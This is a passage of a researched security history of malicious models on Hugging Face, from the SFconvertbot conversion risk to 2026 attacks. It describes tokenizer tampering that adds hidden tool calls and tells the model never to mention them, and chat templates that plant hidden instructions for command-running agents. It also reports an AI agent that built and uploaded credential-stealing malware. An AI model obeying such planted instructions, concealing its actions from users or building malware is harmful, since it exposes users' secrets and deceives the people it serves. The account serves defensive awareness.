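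The Google model also offers some evidence that owners trusted the bot. The repository's maintainers had accepted only SFconvertbot's pull request and had refused another that changed the model's description. This is only one example, but it supports HiddenLayer's argument that the official account's name was useful to an attacker. Without the bot's token, an attacker would have had to persuade owners to accept files from an unfamiliar account.

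These figures are not counts of compromised models. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model and identified no altered model elsewhere. A conversion made before an attacker took over the service would have been sound, although someone holding the token could have offered a replacement later. HiddenLayer asked whether anyone had already compromised the service and advised owners to check their repositories. The question was reasonable because the audit had made the method public in May 2023, but HiddenLayer had no evidence that anyone had used it.

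As a remedy, HiddenLayer proposed scanning models for malicious content before opening them, which is the product it sells. It did not mention weights_only, the free setting that the auditors had recommended for this script.

### Loading a conversion before the owner accepted it

Owners could refuse a pull request, which was an important safeguard, but some people used converted files before the owner had decided. Hugging Face's Diffusers documentation explained how to load a file directly from an open request. SFconvertbot also notified owners that the widgets on a model's page, which let visitors try the model, would use the converted file even if the owner had not accepted it ("even if this is not merged").

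Transformers automated this in version 4.36, released in December 2023. Its developers had prepared the change, Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated*, in November. When a user required Safetensors and the repository had no such file, the library looked for an open pull request containing a conversion and loaded the file from there. If it found none, it requested one from the Space, waited for the new pull request to open and loaded that file. The repository's owner did not have to approve anything. Hugging Face's *transformers 4.36.0* described the feature as conversion "on-the-fly server-side".

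HiddenLayer did not mention this route, although it would have strengthened its argument. An attacker in control of the service could have supplied altered weights to a user within minutes, without the owner's knowledge. The library's code looked for requests opened by the bot, to guard against files from other accounts, but a hijacked service would have used the bot's real account.

The exposure was limited because the feature worked only for people who had switched on the setting that requires Safetensors, and it skipped gated repositories, whose owners decide who may download the files. Because the library loaded a Safetensors file, an attacker could have changed how the model behaved but could not have run code on the user's computer this way. Still, people who switched on the setting were often trying to be careful, and it could give them a file that the model's owner had never seen.

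After HiddenLayer's report, the developers briefly made conversion automatic for models without Safetensors files. Hugging Face's *Release v4.39.0* lists both that change and another that reverted it.

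## Hugging Face's response, and malicious models on the hub up to 2026

HiddenLayer says it contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give the company time to shut down the conversion service or add safeguards. It does not say how much time it gave or whether Hugging Face replied. Hugging Face appears never to have commented publicly on the finding, so the best evidence of its response is the conversion script.

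### The repair of the conversion script

Hugging Face has since turned on weights_only in the script. Four dated copies help to narrow down when.

| Copy | Date of the copy | How it opened PyTorch files |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own script | About August 2023 | Without restrictions |
| A user's duplicate on Hugging Face | 9 June 2024 | With weights_only |
| Another user's edited copy on Hugging Face | 21 June 2024 | Without restrictions |
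| Hugging Face's own script | 10 March 2026 | With weights_only |

Anyone can duplicate a Space, and the duplicate keeps the script as it was when it was copied. One duplicate on Hugging Face had a script almost three years old, so the unrestricted copy of 21 June may come from an earlier version. The copy of 9 June suggests that the official script had the setting by then, less than four months after HiddenLayer's report, although the copy's owner could have added it. The official script certainly had the setting by March 2026. It is unclear whether Hugging Face added it before or after HiddenLayer published its report.

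A file like HiddenLayer's should now stop the conversion with an error. The drawback is that the service can no longer convert files that contain anything beyond tensors and simple data types.

HiddenLayer had also argued that untrusted code should never run in the same application as an important public service. Hugging Face does not seem to have separated the two. In the March 2026 script, one function still opens the untrusted file and then submits the pull request, so the program that reads the file can also act as SFconvertbot. The account's safety therefore depends heavily on weights_only, which has had flaws.

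Before converting a model, the script looks for an earlier pull request with the same title. The June 2024 version accepted one from any account and directed the user to it, so a stranger could have passed off a file as an official conversion. The March 2026 version also checks that SFconvertbot opened the request.

The service is still in use. Hugging Face listed the Space as running in March 2026, about two months after the latest change to the script. In October 2025, Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* still recommended it as the easiest way to convert a model.

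A similar weakness led to a serious intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets. Like the conversion service, that machine opened outsiders' files automatically. The intruder then collected credentials and reached other internal systems.

### Safer defaults for weights

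Over the same years, developers made it less common for weight files to run code. After the 2023 audit, EleutherAI announced that it, Hugging Face and the image-generation company Stability AI would move towards making Safetensors their default. Hugging Face contributed the format to the Linux Foundation, the parent body of the PyTorch Foundation, in March 2026, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* called the format "a de facto standard" for distributing open models. In the same announcement, two Hugging Face employees described the contribution as a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default", which implies that people were still using unsafe ones.

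PyTorch took longer to protect people who kept using pickle. As mikaylagawarecki explained, it didn't start warning users until version 2.4 that weights_only would become the default in version 2.6. People who use older versions or turn the setting off still lack this protection.

Around the time of HiddenLayer's 2024 report, attackers and researchers were still uploading pickle malware to the hub. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one model that tried to give a remote machine control of the user's computer. It adds that this model and many others flagged at the time seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them.

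A repository usually contains much more than weights, however. It may have a page of instructions, Python scripts, settings files, and files that control how a language model reads and writes text. Neither Safetensors nor weights_only protects users from malicious content in these other files, and the most prominent attacks of 2026 used such files.

### A fake OpenAI release

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

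The script, loader.py, first displayed fake training output. Then a function whose name suggested a file check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. Because the command was stored there, the attackers could change it without editing the repository. On Windows, it led through two more downloads to a program that stole passwords. On Mac or Linux, the command failed without an error message.

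The final program collected passwords and session cookies saved in browsers, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and screenshots. When HiddenLayer ran it in a sandbox, it sent data to a remote server. The program did not install itself permanently, since one run was enough to take what the attackers wanted. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it. It also warned that stolen cookies can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second login step.

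The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. In its first notice, HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely artificially inflated", and it later wrote that the numbers were "almost certainly" inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits, which is good evidence that most of the likes were fake. HiddenLayer published no similar analysis of the downloads, though whoever faked the likes also had reason to fake downloads, and the number of people who ran the script is unknown.

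Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with names based on popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address, which strongly suggests that the same people were behind both. HiddenLayer also found an overlap with a campaign on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript packages, but called this link only possible. Hugging Face removed the privacy-filter repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

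The script would have stolen the user's passwords whatever format the weights were in, even if the repository's Safetensors file was safe to load.

Others exploited the hub's reputation in similar ways later in the year. In October, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* on fake models that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, including a popular one that contained no neural network. In December, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, described pages that steered visitors towards password-stealing software.

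### Altered tokenizers

Four days after the privacy-filter discovery, HiddenLayer published an attack that does not require the user to run a script. Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, altered the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for a language model and converts the model's output back into text. Each number stands for a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and many models on the hub keep the full list in a plain text file called tokenizer.json. If an attacker changes the text beside one number, the new text appears whenever the model outputs that number, even though the weights are unchanged.

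Divyanshu showed three versions of the attack, using the vocabulary of a model called Phi-4:

- One changed the punctuation that occurs near the start of every web address, so that each address the model wrote led through an attacker's server.
- Another replaced a command that lists files with one that deletes a file.
- The third changed the bracket that ends a list of tool calls, which are the model's requests to run other programs. Every list then included an extra request that the model had not made.

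In HiddenLayer's video, the extra request sent secret keys from the test computer to an outside server. The server's reply contained an instruction to the model never to mention the request, and the model completed the user's task as usual.

The attack works with models stored as Safetensors or ONNX, which use the separate text file. It also works with GGUF, which keeps the list inside the model file and is a popular format for running language models on a personal computer. Retraining a model on new data does not normally remove the change, because the tokenizer stays the same.

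Divyanshu demonstrated the attack in a test environment and reported no real cases. The worst effects require a model with permission to run commands. A model without that permission could still show a user false text or harmful links. The file-deletion test was easy to notice because the deletion command appeared in the model's answer.

Divyanshu argued that a changed tokenizer is "far easier to overlook" than malicious weights. This is plausible because few people check the file, but the change is much easier to find if someone looks. A person can read the file and compare it with the original developer's copy, whereas altered weights are just numbers. NVIDIA, which has described a similar weakness, notes that people can easily understand and edit tokenizer files. Divyanshu acknowledged that others had already altered tokenizers to change when a model refuses a request or to make it use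 more computing time. HiddenLayer's contribution was to use the method against models that run tools.

### Trojans and hidden instructions in GGUF models

By November 2026, attackers were using another text component, the chat template, on the hub itself. A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the form a language model expects. It can also add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that a scan by the Malspark project found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

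The first account, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows trojan that gives an attacker remote control attached after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files ignore anything after the weights, so the models worked normally. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the chat templates so that each model began its answers with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. This method would not work with a Safetensors file, because the loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

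HiddenLayer's ransomware demonstration in 2022 also hid a program in a model file, but a pickle instruction started it as soon as the model loaded. GGUF has no such instruction, so Mir2k needed a person to copy and run the command.

The other account, timdedid, aimed its three models at AI agents that can run commands on a computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), a user who typed "What is" activated hidden instructions for the agent to download and run a script.

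The hub had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November: 1,488 and 458 for the two from Mir2k, and 482 for the three from timdedid. Düzgün calls these "victims" in the article's title but notes in the text that the hub counts downloads, not people. Downloading or loading a model did not by itself infect a computer, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the template that asked the user to start it. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far smaller than the number of downloads.

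The scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of them, about 7%, contained GGUF files. Five malicious repositories would be about one in 45,000 of those. Malspark checked for poisoned chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files, but not for pickle malware or scripts like the one in the privacy-filter repository, so its result is not an estimate of all the malicious models on the hub.

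*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. One of the malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen compared hashes to confirm that the files were identical. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

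### A campaign run by an AI agent

JFrog found a different attack on 24 November, two days before the Malspark scan. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake version of a Llama language model designed to steal passwords and keys from servers.

The attacker had tried three ways to run the code. A settings file directed Hugging Face's Transformers library to Python scripts in the repository, which the library runs only if the user turns on trust_remote_code. Two pickle files contained the same malicious code. The chat template was written to break out of the program that processes it. PyTorch's new default blocks the pickle files, and Transformers processes templates in a restricted environment that blocks the chat template's attack. With both libraries up to date and on their default settings, the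 code could run only if the user agreed to run the repository's scripts. Some other model-serving programs process templates without these restrictions.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the machine used to create it, apparently as a test. It posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including a key for an AI service, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from these, with high confidence, that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

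Five hours later, the same account published a second model that contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because there was no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else.
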